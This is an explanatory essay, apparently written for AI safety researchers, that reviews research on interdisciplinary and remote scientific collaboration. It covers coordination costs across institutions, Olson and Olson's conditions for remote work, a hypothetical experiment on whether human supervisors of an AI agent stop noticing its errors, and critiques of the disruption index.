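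The benchmark may still be a good guide to what AI can do for trained virologists, whom the trial did not study. More practised users might also have got more out of the models, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. The mistake is using one score for both trained virologists and users like those in the trial. A team could avoid this by stating next to each score which users the test is meant to represent.

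Roytburg and Miller describe a broader version of the problem, in which safety researchers use benchmarks as stand-ins for ethical standards. A model can pass a test for offensive language while still giving worse advice to some groups of patients. If the engineer reports the pass as "safe" and the ethicist assumes this includes the advice given to patients, the shared test has made their cooperation worse.

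### Several meanings of "alignment"

Safety and ethics researchers also use the word "alignment" differently. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers treat it as a problem of control and often as a formal property they can verify, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice and ask whose interests the system's objective represents. Suppose an engineer and an ethicist work on a chatbot that advises patients. The engineer trains it on patients' ratings of its answers and finds that it now gives the answers they prefer. The ethicist finds that nearly all the ratings came from young, healthy people. They can disagree about whether the chatbot is aligned and both be right, because each means something different by the word.

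*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) examined 281 computational linguistics papers on the social side of alignment to find out how often researchers leave the term's meaning open. Annotators labelled what each paper was trying to align a system to do, and the most common label was "underspecified". They worked from titles and abstracts, so some of these papers may define their aim in the full text. But when Dönmez and Falenska read a selection more closely, they found that researchers also often left out the values or norms behind their choices and said little about whose judgements counted.

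They recommend that researchers specify the behaviour they want, the value or norm behind it, how they will train and test for it, and the theory that justifies these choices. In the chatbot example, writing down the second item would have exposed the disagreement before anyone collected ratings. A small project may not need the full list, but partners who can't fill in the first two items together don't yet have a common project, even if both call it alignment.

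### Telling useful looseness from confusion

The evidence that shared objects improve results is weak. Star and Griesemer studied one museum, and Galison's examples are histories without a comparison group. *Life in the Trading Zone* reports on a marketing company whose staff coordinated by making their work visible and legible to one another, and suggests that this helped with speed and learning. But a study of one company can't show how its staff would have done without this. None of these works measures whether teams with a boundary object get better results than similar teams without one, so the advice that follows is reasoning from cases.

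At the museum, disagreements over purpose did no harm because they didn't affect what went into the notebook, but disagreements over how to kill an animal were harmful because a broken skull was useless to the zoologists. A team can check for the same problem by asking each partner separately what they would record and what they would conclude for a few borderline results. In a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, a borderline result might come from a participant who grew healthy cells but lost the label on one sample.

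Partners who record different things when using a shared test, protocol or term are confused about it, and they should resolve the confusion before collecting more data. If they record the same thing but draw different conclusions, the room for interpretation is probably useful until they have to make a joint decision. For example, an engineer and a virologist can disagree for months about what a benchmark score means for beginners, but they need to agree by the time they advise a company on whether to release the model.

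Collaborators are better off leaving some disagreements alone. Cardiff University's page also summarises a study by Rodrigo Ribeiro of interpreters who helped a Japanese steel company transfer technology to a Brazilian one. The interpreters kept relations cordial by preventing people with clashing beliefs and customs from confronting each other directly. Likewise, a sociologist who thinks that talk of human extinction distracts from present harms can run a good trial with an engineer who disagrees. They need to agree on what counts as a success in the laboratory, and arguing about extinction first could easily end the project.

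## Coordinating work across disciplines, institutions and distance

Partners who share a protocol still have to decide who recruits the participants, who repairs the software when it breaks, and when they will next speak. This coordination takes time that they could otherwise spend on research. An AI safety project may have to coordinate across disciplines, institutions and countries at once, because the virologist an engineer needs often works for another organisation far away. Studies of science in general suggest that adding institutions causes more trouble than adding disciplines.

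### More disciplines or more universities

In 1998 and 1999 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a grant programme called Knowledge and Distributed Intelligence (KDI), mainly to support research that combined computing with other sciences. Researchers from the funded projects described their results at a workshop. NSF's *Taking Stock of the KDI* lists four kinds: new ideas, new tools, student training, and outreach, such as a partnership with a drug company. Jonathon Cummings, who had been a postdoc in the programme, then surveyed the grantees to find out what predicted success.

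Cummings and Kiesler (2003), in *Coordination and Success in Multidisciplinary Scientific Collaborations*, report on 62 projects. Projects with lead researchers from more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as the rest and seemed no worse coordinated. Those with lead researchers from more universities, however, were significantly less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes. Bringing people together in person "somewhat" reduced these problems. Cummings and Kiesler changed "somewhat" to "slightly" in the 2005 journal version, whose abstract appears in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*.

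The result for disciplines is reassuring, but a sample of 62 projects could be too small to reveal a modest negative effect. The number of disciplines also doesn't show how far apart they are. Leahey and colleagues found in publication records that combining distant fields slowed scientists down, but citing many fields did not. A team of three kinds of engineers may therefore find coordination easier than a team of one engineer and one anthropologist.

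When Cummings and Kiesler analysed 3,911 pairs of collaborators from a larger set of projects in 2008, they did find that differences in discipline weakened the working tie between two people. Distance weakened it too, but both effects were smaller if the pair had already done a project together. This agrees with Leahey's finding that the penalty for interdisciplinary work was smaller among repeat collaborators.

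### Why more universities meant fewer results

Cummings and Kiesler (2007) studied 491 NSF projects in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*. Two coordination activities stood out as predictors of success. These were dividing responsibility for tasks, so that everyone knows, for example, who will run the statistics, and passing knowledge between investigators, as when a virologist teaches engineers to read a laboratory record. Projects with more universities coordinated less and produced fewer results.

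Cummings and Kiesler wanted to know whether the lack of coordination accounted for the poorer results. They used a mediation analysis, which in its usual form has four steps:

1. Measure how much results fall with each extra university.
2. Measure how much coordination falls with each extra university (*a*).
3. Among projects with the same number of universities, measure how much results rise with each extra coordination activity (*b*).
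4. Multiply *a* by *b* and compare the product with the fall in step 1.

Cummings and Kiesler concluded that insufficient coordination explained the poorer results of multi-university projects. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each extra university is associated with 0.5 fewer coordination activities and 0.2 fewer results, and that each activity is associated with 0.4 more results. The missing coordination would then account for the whole loss (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2), and a project with five universities would do as well as a project with one if it coordinated as much.

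If they are right, the loss is avoidable, but the analysis can't prove it because nobody assigned some teams to coordinate more than others. A capable leader might both divide the work clearly and choose a better research question, and investigators may share more knowledge when a project is already going well. The participants also reported the outcomes themselves, and people who are pleased with a project may remember both its meetings and its achievements more favorably. A funder could test the idea by paying for a coordinator on a randomly chosen half of its multi-university projects.

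The projects also date from a time when video calls and shared online documents were much less common, so distance may be less of a problem now. But better technology does little about the differences between institutions. In *Organization Theory and New Ways of Working in Science* (2011), Cummings and Kiesler describe how accounting rules and legal barriers stopped one project from moving equipment between universities. Other partners had teaching terms that didn't match. Slides published by INSciTS, a network for research on scientific teamwork, also list differences in ethics review, patent agreements, author order and the journals that count towards promotion. Several lead scientists also told Cummings and Kiesler that most scientists never receive management training.

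The number of possible links between partners also grows faster than the number of partners:

links = n(n − 1) / 2

Five partners have 10 possible links and ten partners have 45. Many partners never need to speak to each other, though, and a project that divides its tasks well has fewer links to maintain. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), an essay on research funding, suggests that groups of about five to ten partner organisations can often coordinate directly. It also proposes tracking the ratio of staff time spent on coordination to time spent on research, as an early warning. Both suggestions are one practitioner's rules of thumb.

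Other research seems to contradict the NSF findings. Hall, Vogel and colleagues (2018), in *The Science of Team Science*, reviewed 109 quantitative studies and found that teams spanning institutions and countries generally produced more papers and had more scientific impact than less dispersed teams. But 62% of the studies relied on publication data, which may miss collaborations that failed before publishing. Cummings and Kiesler started from funded projects, so they could include those that achieved little. Successful researchers may also find it easier to attract partners elsewhere, which would make dispersed teams look better than they are.

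One study in the review makes a fairer comparison by holding the number of authors, departments and countries constant. In that study, papers from more institutions had fewer readers and citations. Extra institutions may therefore help mainly when they bring in people or knowledge that the team lacks.

### Four conditions for remote work

Cummings and Kiesler measured how much coordination teams did. In *Distance Matters* (2000), Olson and Olson drew on more than ten years of laboratory experiments and visits to companies and scientific projects to explain why only some work succeeds at a distance. They concluded that remote work has a good chance of succeeding under four conditions.

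| Condition | Meaning | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Partners share knowledge and know that they share it | Let partners who lack it travel to meet, or at least use video |
| Loose coupling | One person's task rarely depends on frequent or complicated exchange with another's | Give ambiguous, interdependent work to people in the same place |
| Readiness to collaborate | Partners need each other's information and gain from sharing their own | Change the rewards before introducing new tools |
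| Readiness to use the technology | Partners already have the equipment and habits that a tool requires | Introduce advanced tools in small steps |

Coupling can change during a project. People who write an article together usually plan it in close discussion, which is tight coupling, and then draft their sections separately.

At one company, six software teams whose members worked together in one large room produced twice the company's average output per unit of staff time. The company measured output in "function points", which adjust for the complexity of the software. The teams also finished a given amount of software in a third of the usual time. People overheard when a colleague was stuck and joined in, and they could refer to an idea by glancing at a chart on the wall. They had feared constant interruptions, but came to like the arrangement and moved to nearby cubicles when they needed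 to concentrate.

Olson and Olson warn that the shared room was only one of several differences. The teams had also learned a new development method, worked on nothing else, and moved in at a stage that seemed to suit an intense effort. Their output was double the company's average, not double that of remote teams, so the result doesn't measure how much distance reduces output. Six teams are also far too little evidence for a safety organisation to expect a shared office to double its output.

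In their laboratory experiments, groups of three people who already knew each other had 90 minutes to design an automatic post office. Remote groups with a shared editor and only an audio link produced poorer designs than groups in the same room. Remote groups with video produced designs that were as good, but spent more effort clarifying what they meant and organising the work. A programme that judged only the finished designs would miss this extra effort.

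Partners with less common ground needed video more. In another experiment, pairs of people from different countries, speaking English as a second language, had to reconcile two slightly different maps. They did significantly better with video than with sound alone, because they could gesture and see when the other person was confused. People who shared a language and culture did well with sound alone. An engineer and a psychologist who speak the same language may still resemble the pairs from different countries when they discuss an experiment, though the study didn't compare disciplines.

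The successful remote projects that Olson and Olson observed had either loosely coupled work or partners with a great deal in common. At a telecommunications company, more than 1,000 engineers at four main sites could maintain the same software because everyone followed a shared process and knew who was allowed to change each part. Newcomers took about two years to learn all this. Remote colleagues who tried to do tightly coupled work, such as designing software, tended to give up and divide the project so that each site could do its part alone.

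Motivation mattered as much as technology. Olson and Olson spent several years encouraging AIDS researchers to share data online. Many senior scientists stayed away because they feared someone else would use their data to make a discovery and get the credit. Scientists who needed an analysis that only one other laboratory could do were eager to join. A safety team that asks a biologist for unpublished data is likely to meet the same fear unless the two first agree on who will get credit.

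Even willing partners can misread each other when they work in different places and on different schedules. A car company held its weekly video meeting at 7:30 on Friday morning in the United States, which was afternoon in France and outside normal working hours. The French engineers didn't complain to the manager, but they gave one-word answers to almost every item. The Americans could easily have taken this for a lack of interest in the project.

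### How later research changed the advice

Olson and Olson presented their conditions as hypotheses that still needed testing. Of these conditions, technology has changed the most since then. Many teams now use video calls, group messaging and shared documents every day. In 2021, Judith Olson said technology was getting closer to replicating the office.

Loosely coupled work is easier to do remotely, but people doing it can more easily forget a distant partner. Tightly coupled tasks can push remote workers to coordinate better, as Bjørn and colleagues found in a 2014 study of four groups that routinely worked at a distance. People who can't finish their own part without a distant colleague have a strong reason to stay in touch.

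The two findings are compatible if distance causes two problems. Remote partners find it hard to settle an ambiguous question together, which is a reason to meet for that stage. They also tend to drift apart when their tasks are separate, so there is reason to keep some task that requires both of them. Cummings and Kiesler's result suggests that drifting is common, since the projects that most needed to coordinate did so the least.

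A team can also work well internally but still fail its partners. *A “Distance Matters” Paradox* (2022) reports on ten months of observation at a US national laboratory with about 2,000 employees, most of whom worked remotely during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers joined online meetings and conducted 60 interviews. The laboratory's 80-member central computing team adapted easily. Its members divided the work clearly, solved problems together in a chat program and kept joking with one another.

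The scientists who relied on this team were much less happy. They described having to translate their problems into the language of business computing, and some had stopped asking for help. A summer intern who couldn't connect to the network received three case numbers and had to explain the problem again to each new person. The computing staff thought a reply within a few business days was reasonable, but some experiments needed support around the clock. Some of these problems predated the pandemic, but remote work meant that scientists could no longer stop a familiar colleague in the corridor.

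Tools that may have suited individual teams made it harder for those teams to work together. A survey of about a tenth of the staff found that they used nine communication tools, 21 project management tools and 26 places to store data. One employee who worked with several teams had to use nine tools, although two would have covered everything she needed.

The laboratory's purchasing team did better by placing some of its contacts inside the scientific groups. Many had worked with scientists for decades, understood both sides and could correct orders in the purchasing system themselves. During the pandemic the team scored 93 out of 100 in its survey of the groups it served, its best result in seven years. The embedded staff may not fully explain that score, since the team had scored 91 two years before the pandemic and already had experience working from home. Ordering equipment is also more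 routine than supporting an experiment, but the model is still promising for AI safety, where a psychologist could spend part of each week in the engineers' meetings.

Information can still fail to get through when each side has one contact person. The head of computing set up a council of managers from the computing and scientific groups, but complained that messages passed through four levels before they reached the people doing the work. An embedded person helps most if she does some of the work herself and can answer questions without asking someone else first.

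### What partners need to settle early

For *Calibrating collaboration*, McGregor and Thompson (2025) interviewed five people from outside computing who had worked successfully with computer security researchers: a legal scholar and litigator, a social scientist, a journalism professor, a human rights specialist and a user interface designer. All five had recently co-authored papers at leading computing venues, and four had kept up such partnerships for well over a decade. Most of their advice comes from problems they ran into.

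Participants at a workshop on AI and law found that computer scientists used "differential privacy" to mean a mathematical guarantee that nobody can identify an individual's data, while lawyers used it to mean a broad approach covering several privacy interests. A misunderstanding like this can last for months because neither side has any reason to ask what the other means. McGregor and Thompson recommend writing down a shared vocabulary.

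The legal scholar needed to know what the security experts could prove, because a court may require a different level of confidence than a scientific journal does. A psychologist and an engineer similarly have to agree on how many participants a study needs.

Security specialists wanted the safest possible system, but a designer pointed out that people would abandon an unpleasant system for a less secure one. She made more progress by asking whether a step could be shorter, since engineers value efficiency, and by showing prototypes instead of arguing about principles.

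**Rewards.** McGregor and Thompson call the results each profession values "currencies." The journalism professor won a competitive NSF grant with her computing partners, but her own department treated it as if she had done nothing. The social scientist's department counted journal articles, so she had to explain to colleagues that computer security researchers publish their best work at conferences. Partners can sometimes solve this by planning one publication for each field, but that means extra work for everyone.

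A $1,000 research grant is generous in journalism, but it was too little for a computer scientist's department, so a promising partnership ended. Computing partners also brought fixed deadlines and writing software that the social scientist hated but learned to use.

Funders can help partners work this out. One funder trained several mixed teams together in "design thinking", a method for defining a problem before choosing a solution. The journalism professor found this very helpful because nobody could start from their own discipline's usual approach. McGregor and Thompson suggest that learning something that is new to all of them puts partners on an equal footing.

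Five interviews are too few to establish which of these agreements matter most. All the interviewees had also succeeded, and people whose partnerships failed may have had the same conversations. Hall and colleagues mention ready-made templates for agreements between scientific collaborators, but they list their effectiveness as a question for future research. The main argument for early agreement is therefore that spending an afternoon on authorship and vocabulary is much less trouble than having a dispute after a year of work.

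### An alignment team and a psychology laboratory

Suppose four engineers at an alignment organisation in London want to know whether people who supervise an AI agent stop noticing its mistakes after weeks when it makes very few. Three psychologists in Toronto study how attention fades during monotonous work. The two groups plan an experiment in which participants check an agent's work for a month while the engineers plant occasional errors in it.

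The engineers and psychologists have little common ground at first. To the engineers, "control" means preventing a model from causing harm even if it tries to, while to the psychologists it means a comparison group. The psychologists may not know that the agent can respond differently to the same request on two occasions, and the engineers may not realise that people search harder for errors once they suspect a test. A glossary would clear up the first problem but probably not the other two. It would help more if the psychologists tried planting an error themselves and the engineers sat through a session as participants.

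Choosing the errors requires the closest coordination of any part of the project. The engineers know which mistakes a real agent would make, and the psychologists know which mistakes are too obvious or too obscure to reveal anything about attention. Every suggestion from one side may change the other side's plans, so this is the best use of a week together in Toronto. By the end of the week, they should have a written list of errors and a rule for deciding whether a participant has caught one.

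The engineers can then build the agent while the psychologists recruit participants, with little need to talk. This is convenient, but the two groups are most likely to drift apart at this stage. They could prevent this by reviewing ten recorded practice sessions together every week. The engineers would notice when the agent had failed in a way nobody planned, and the psychologists would notice when a participant had seen an error but not bothered to report it. Normal working hours in the two cities overlap from about two to five in the afternoon in London, and holding the call in that window on Tuesdays would avoid the car company's mistake.

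Both groups want the answer, but the engineers need it before developers replace the model being tested. A doctoral student in Toronto needs a first-author journal article, which may take two years. They could agree on a short technical report led by an engineer and a longer article led by the student. Before collecting data, they also need to agree that both groups may publish whatever they find. If the London organisation wants to keep an embarrassing result private, the student should know that before she commits a year to the project.

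Everyone knows the technology, but the groups use different tools. The university may require recordings of participants to stay on its server, while the engineers keep everything in a code repository. The groups need to agree on one place to store data and one to record decisions, and the engineers should test their access to the server before the first participant arrives. Otherwise a routine security check could delay the experiment by weeks.

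The seven people have 21 possible links, 12 of which connect London with Toronto. Naming one contact on each side would limit routine messages between the cities to a single link, but a question about the agent might pass through two people before it reached someone who could answer it. If the budget allows, one of the engineers could work in the Toronto laboratory during the pilot, when unexpected problems are most likely. She could repair the agent on the spot and see firsthand why participants were confused.

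If the group later decides it needs a statistician, Cummings and Kiesler's findings suggest looking first at the Toronto university, because someone there would add a discipline without adding another ethics committee, contract or calendar. A statistician at a third institution would have to be considerably better suited to the project to justify the extra coordination.

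## Whether remote teams produce fewer new ideas

Cummings and Kiesler relied on what researchers reported about their own projects. Other studies have looked for signs of new ideas in citation records, which don't depend on self-reports and cover millions of teams. The best-known of these studies found that teams spread across cities produce slightly fewer new ideas than teams in one city. However, it relies mainly on the disruption index, and later work has found a serious flaw in that measure.

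### How the disruption index works

Funk and Owen-Smith introduced the index in 2017 to study patents, and others soon applied it to scientific papers. The reasoning is that when a paper sends a field in a new direction, later researchers cite it and stop citing the older work it drew on. When a paper extends older work, they cite both. A paper's score is

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

Here N_F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N_B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and N_R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. Scores run from −1 to 1. Researchers call a paper disruptive if its score is above zero and developing if it is below.

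Suppose a paper on how people supervise AI agents has five references. Ten later papers cite it. Six of those cite none of its references, and four cite at least one. Another ten papers cite the references but not the paper. Its score is (6 − 4) / (6 + 4 + 10) = 0.10, so it counts as slightly disruptive. For comparison, Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, and the 2001 paper on the human genome scores −0.017.

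The index works only if citations show where ideas came from. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, point out that authors also cite papers to criticise them, to persuade readers or out of habit. Nobody knows how much these other citations distort a given score.

### Distance and disruption in 20 million papers

*Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2023) studied 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patent applications from 1976 to 2020. It classed a team as onsite if all its members worked in the same city, even at different institutions, and as remote otherwise. As the average distance between members rose from zero to more than 600 kilometres, the share of disruptive papers fell from 28% to 22%, and the share of disruptive patents fell from 67% to 55%.

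Remote teams also tend to be larger and more recent than onsite teams, and their members are further into their careers. When Lin and colleagues accounted for these differences step by step, most of the gap for papers disappeared. The samples change somewhat in the last two rows, so the steps are approximate.

| Differences accounted for so far | Remaining gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8 |
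| Team size | 3.8 |
| Publication before or after 2000 | 2.6 |
| Research field | 2.6 |
| Individual scientist | 1.5 |
| Career age, mix of disciplines, strength of ties between members | 0.9 |

With all variables included in the model, the predicted share of disruptive papers was 20.4% for onsite teams and 19.5% for teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart. For patents, the shares were 58.2% and 56.5%. A programme whose fellows wrote 100 papers would lose about one disruptive paper by working remotely, which is too small a loss for anyone to notice. The difference is statistically significant only because the sample is so large.

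Papers by more distant teams, however, received more citations in their first five years, so an evaluator who counted citations would prefer remote teams. Lin and colleagues left out conference papers because citation habits differ between types of publication. Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, so the study covers technical AI safety poorly.

### Who helps conceive the research

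Lin and colleagues also looked at what each author had done, using the contribution statements from 89,575 papers published in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE* from 2003 to 2020. They then compared what each of 21,373 scientists did in onsite teams with what the same scientist did in remote teams.

| Task | Share who contributed in onsite teams | Share who contributed in remote teams |
|---|---|---|
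| Conceiving the research | 63% | 51% |
| Writing the paper | 60% | 49% |
| Analysing data | 58% | 50% |
| Performing experiments | 42% | 43% |

Part of the 12-point drop in conceiving research comes from team size. Remote teams are larger, and the share of members who help conceive the work falls as a team grows. After Lin and colleagues accounted for team size, field and period, the drop was 5.4 points, still six times the remaining gap in disruption.

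Remote work also seemed to widen the gap between junior and senior researchers. In onsite teams, two authors had about a 34% chance of conceiving the research together, whether or not one was much more cited than the other. In remote teams, the chance was 33% for equally cited authors but 23% when one had 10,000 times as many citations. This is worrying for fellowships, which usually pair a newcomer with an established mentor.

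These findings may matter more to a cross-disciplinary project than the disruption scores. They come from what authors reported doing, so they don't depend on how others later cited the paper. They also concern something a team can change. A psychologist who joins after the engineers have chosen the question can improve the experiment, but it is too late for her to point out that the question is wrong. A remote team could avoid this by inviting her to the first planning meetings.

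The contribution statements don't prove that distance shuts people out. Teams often recruit a distant partner to do a particular analysis for a project they have already planned, which would by itself give the partner a smaller role. Lin and colleagues partly addressed this by following 15,294 pairs of scientists who had worked together both onsite and remotely. The chance that both helped conceive a project was 33.5% onsite and 28.3% remotely, but the difference shrank to two percentage points after they accounted for team size, field and period. The same pair may also take on different kinds of projects once they live far apart, and a project conceived by fewer people doesn't necessarily contain fewer ideas.

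### Longer reference lists lower the score

The paper on AI agents illustrates the flaw in the disruption index. Suppose its authors had added 15 background references and changed nothing else. Two of the six papers that cited it but none of its original references also cite an added one, so they move from N_F to N_B. Another 80 papers cite the added references but not the paper itself. The score becomes (4 − 6) / (4 + 6 + 90) = −0.02. The paper now counts as developing, although its findings and the ten papers citing it are the same.

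The paper became "developing" because two papers moved from N_F to N_B, which made the score negative. The larger N_R moved the score closer to zero but could not have changed its sign by itself. With the original N_F of six and N_B of four, the score would have been (6 − 4) / 100 = 0.02.

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, found the same pattern in 47 million papers. Average scores fell steeply as reference lists grew, turned negative at about 11 references and were lowest at about 30. Papers with longer lists had scores close to zero. To find out how much of the decline was mechanical, they shuffled the citation links at random, which removed any real information about disruption. About 85% of the decline remained.

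Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, compared two article formats at *PNAS*. In 2011 the journal began offering a longer, online-only format, which it reviewed in the same way as ordinary articles. The long articles averaged 57 references and the ordinary ones 41, while team sizes and citation counts were nearly the same. The long articles had disruption scores closer to zero, and the difference in reference counts accounted for the whole gap. A longer page limit is unlikely to have made the research less original.

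### The dispute over small teams

The flaw matters most for a well-known 2019 study in *Nature*, which reported that small teams disrupt science while large teams develop it. Lingfei Wu, who co-wrote it, later also worked on the distance study. Huang and Xie tested the claim by randomly deleting references from larger teams' papers until their reference lists were as short as those of single-author papers. When they recalculated the scores, larger teams had the higher scores, whether citations were counted for two years, 30 years or without limit. They present this as a check on the measure and do not claim that adding authors makes a paper more disruptive, since deleting references also changes which older works the index counts.

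They also proposed a new index that scores a paper against each of its references separately and averages the scores. In the original example, suppose two of the ten papers citing the paper also cite one of its references, and eight other papers cite only that reference. The score for that reference is (8 − 2) / (8 + 2 + 8) = 0.33. An extra reference adds a score to the average without changing the others. Larger teams were more disruptive on this measure too, in all four broad areas of science.

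Huang and Xie then tested both indexes on six collections of celebrated papers, including Nobel Prize-winning work. The new index ranked a celebrated paper above an ordinary one 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the collection. The old index did so 26% to 79% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

This is strong evidence against the old index but weaker evidence for the new one. Celebrated papers are usually heavily cited, and such papers tend to score well on the new index because they have more citations than any single paper they reference. The index may therefore partly measure fame. Huang and Xie acknowledge that scores on the new index also tend to rise with the length of the reference list, so it may give larger teams higher scores for reasons unrelated to new ideas.

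Lin, Li and Wu (2025) defend the 2019 result in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*. They used a statistical model to account for reference length and citation counts. Larger teams looked more disruptive over the first five years of citations, but small teams looked more disruptive over ten years or more. They argue that small teams' best papers take longer to gain recognition. This conflicts with Huang and Xie's result, which favoured larger teams even after 30 years. The two groups corrected for reference length in different ways, and the choice of correction apparently determines whether small or large teams look more disruptive.

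Some researchers think it is wrong to correct for reference length at all. *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026), which uses a version of the index for another purpose, omits the correction because reference length is built into the index and adjusting for it would remove part of what the index measures. This objection has some merit, because a new paper may have few predecessors to cite. But the *PNAS* articles show that reference lists can also grow for reasons that have little to do with originality, and a comparison that ignores this will wrongly count long articles as unoriginal.

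Leibel and Bornmann ran every combination of data and statistical choices they considered plausible. Small teams kept their advantage, but it was so small that they doubted its practical relevance. Their study came before Huang and Xie's and doesn't show which correction is right. For someone planning a project, the size of the effect probably matters more than its direction, so the index gives little reason to leave out a statistician the project needs, whoever is right about small teams.

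### What the flaw means for distance

Huang and Xie studied team size, so their results don't show that the distance penalty is false. Lin and colleagues avoided part of the problem with the index by counting the papers with scores above zero, because a larger N_R can't move a score across zero. The clearest demonstrations of the flaw concern the part they avoided. The comparison at *PNAS* ignored whether scores were positive or negative, and in Huang and Xie's shuffled networks the average score fell towards zero but never became negative.

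The other part, the movement of papers from N_F to N_B, could still affect the distance result. If remote teams write longer reference lists, more of their papers will fall below zero for that reason alone. Petersen and colleagues pointed out that the regressions by Lin and colleagues did not account for the number of references.

Petersen and colleagues also criticised the study's regressions for dividing papers only into those from before and after 2000, which means a paper from 2002 and one from 2018 can count as the same period. Reference lists grew a great deal in between. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. Teams became more dispersed over the same decades, so remote papers are more likely to come from years when lists were long. Petersen and colleagues warn that almost anything that has increased over time will seem to reduce disruption.

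Even a modest bias could account for the entire gap of 0.9 percentage points. Nobody has repeated the distance study with Huang and Xie's corrections. A good test would match remote and onsite papers by exact year and length of reference list, then recalculate the scores. Matching the average length would not be enough, because papers with very short lists tend to have the highest scores. In the 1990s, single authors wrote more of these papers than teams of four did, even though they listed more references on average (28 versus 24).

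Lin and colleagues did use one measure that doesn't depend on references. They found that 0.40% of onsite papers introduced a new scientific concept, compared with 0.32% of remote ones. Among patents, 3.33% of onsite ones and 3.22% of remote ones introduced a new technology code. The result for papers supports their conclusion, but these are unadjusted averages. New concepts were a fifth less common in remote papers, which is about as large as the unadjusted drop in disruptive papers. Adjustment reduced that drop to about 4%, and it might shrink the gap in new concepts just as much.

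Onsite papers may differ from remote ones in the earlier work they combine. In *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition*, Yu, Rahwan and Jia (2025) examined whether a paper's references cite one another. If few do, the paper has brought together work that was previously separate. Onsite teams wrote more papers of this kind than remote teams, and the link between distance and disruption became noticeably weaker once Yu and colleagues accounted for this.

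One explanation is that people in the same place find it easier to combine unrelated ideas. But the finding may also partly reflect how the score is calculated. If a paper's references all belong to one closely connected literature, anyone who cites the paper is likely to cite one of them too, which lowers the paper's score whether or not it is original. Yu and colleagues also found that papers combining separate work receive fewer citations, and later. A fellowship that judges projects after a year could easily overlook them.

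### Has the distance penalty faded?

Video calls and shared documents improved greatly during the years these studies cover, so an average since 1960 may be out of date. In *Disrupting Science*, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) looked for a change over time, using data on 12.9 million teams from 1961 to 2020. They counted work as disruptive if its score was in the top 10%. Carl Benedikt Frey also worked on the later distance study.

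Their main comparison followed the same group of authors before and after they split between institutions. On average, the chance of disruptive work fell by 0.6 percentage points after the split, from about 10%. The drop was clear in every period up to 2010, but there was no clear effect in the 2010s as a whole, and separated teams did better after 2015. The university announced the study under the headline *Long-distance collaboration makes scientific breakthroughs more likely*, which fits only the last few years of the data.

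Chen, Frey and Presidente credit better technology, citing their finding that the penalty was smaller in countries with more broadband connections. They estimate that a penalty of 1 percentage point without broadband would fall to about half a point with 30 subscriptions per 100 people. This evidence is weak, because the broadband effect was significant only at the 10% level.

The apparent reversal after 2015 may only reflect how little time these papers had to collect citations. The data end in 2020, so they had at most five years. Lin, Li and Wu found that larger teams looked more disruptive over such short periods, but less disruptive than smaller teams when they counted more years. Distance might follow the same pattern. Repeating the analysis now, with several more years of citations, would show whether the reversal was real.

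Chen, Frey and Presidente counted a team as distributed if its members belonged to different institutions, even in the same city, so their results may reflect the difficulty of working across institutions as well as the effects of distance. Their cut-off at the top 10% also depends on the size of the scores, so both effects of long reference lists could influence it.

The later study by Lin, Frey and Wu only partly supports the idea that the penalty is fading. The gap narrowed from 1.3 points before 2000 to 0.8 points afterwards. Because the study treats 2000 to 2020 as one period, it can't show whether anything changed after 2010. The penalty has probably become smaller, but the claim that distance now helps has much weaker support.

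### Preprints before and after the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic forced many researchers to work remotely, so it resembles a natural experiment. In *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025) studied 1.6 million papers on arXiv, where researchers post work before journals publish it. Collaboration between institutions had been declining since 2015 but began to rise again around 2021. The average distance between co-authors had been growing for two decades, and it also began to grow faster.

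Venturini and colleagues also counted the citations each paper received in its first year. Among papers that were not about COVID-19, the average rose until 2020 and then fell. They suggest that the loss of face-to-face contact reduced the quality of research.

The data can't show whether remote teams produce fewer new ideas, because the fall is a trend across all papers and the study doesn't compare remote with onsite teams over the same years. The pandemic also closed laboratories, schools and borders, any of which could have harmred research. First-year citations depend on how much other people publish and how quickly databases record it, and both may have changed too. The distance between institutions is also a poor guide to who worked remotely in 2020, when colleagues with neighbouring offices may have met only online. When Venturini and colleagues plotted citations against distance,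 papers in a middle range of distances did best, so greater distance doesn't seem to always mean less impact.

Even if remote work reduced citations, that wouldn't show it reduced new ideas. Yu and colleagues found that papers combining separate bodies of work are more disruptive but collect citations slowly, so a count after one year is a particularly bad test of originality.

It is also unclear whether distance still affects who works with whom. Venturini and colleagues estimated that its influence on collaboration grew from about 2018 to 2021 and then declined until the end of 2023. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) found that the effect of distance on international collaboration has generally increased over time. The two studies cover different publications and use different models, so both could be right. Together they give little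 support to the idea that video calls have made location irrelevant.

### Teams that connect separate groups

Distance may matter less than what a team's members bring from their earlier work. Peng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Diversity Drives Disruptive Scientific Innovation*, tested this on about 260 million papers published since 1900. They looked at who had published with whom before each paper, divided the team into groups with no earlier collaboration between them, and calculated

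structural diversity = number of separate groups / number of team members

The team in the planned experiment has four engineers in London and three psychologists in Toronto. If the engineers have published together and so have the psychologists, but nothing connects the two groups, the team scores 2/7, or about 0.29. Seven engineers who had all worked together would score 1/7, or about 0.14.

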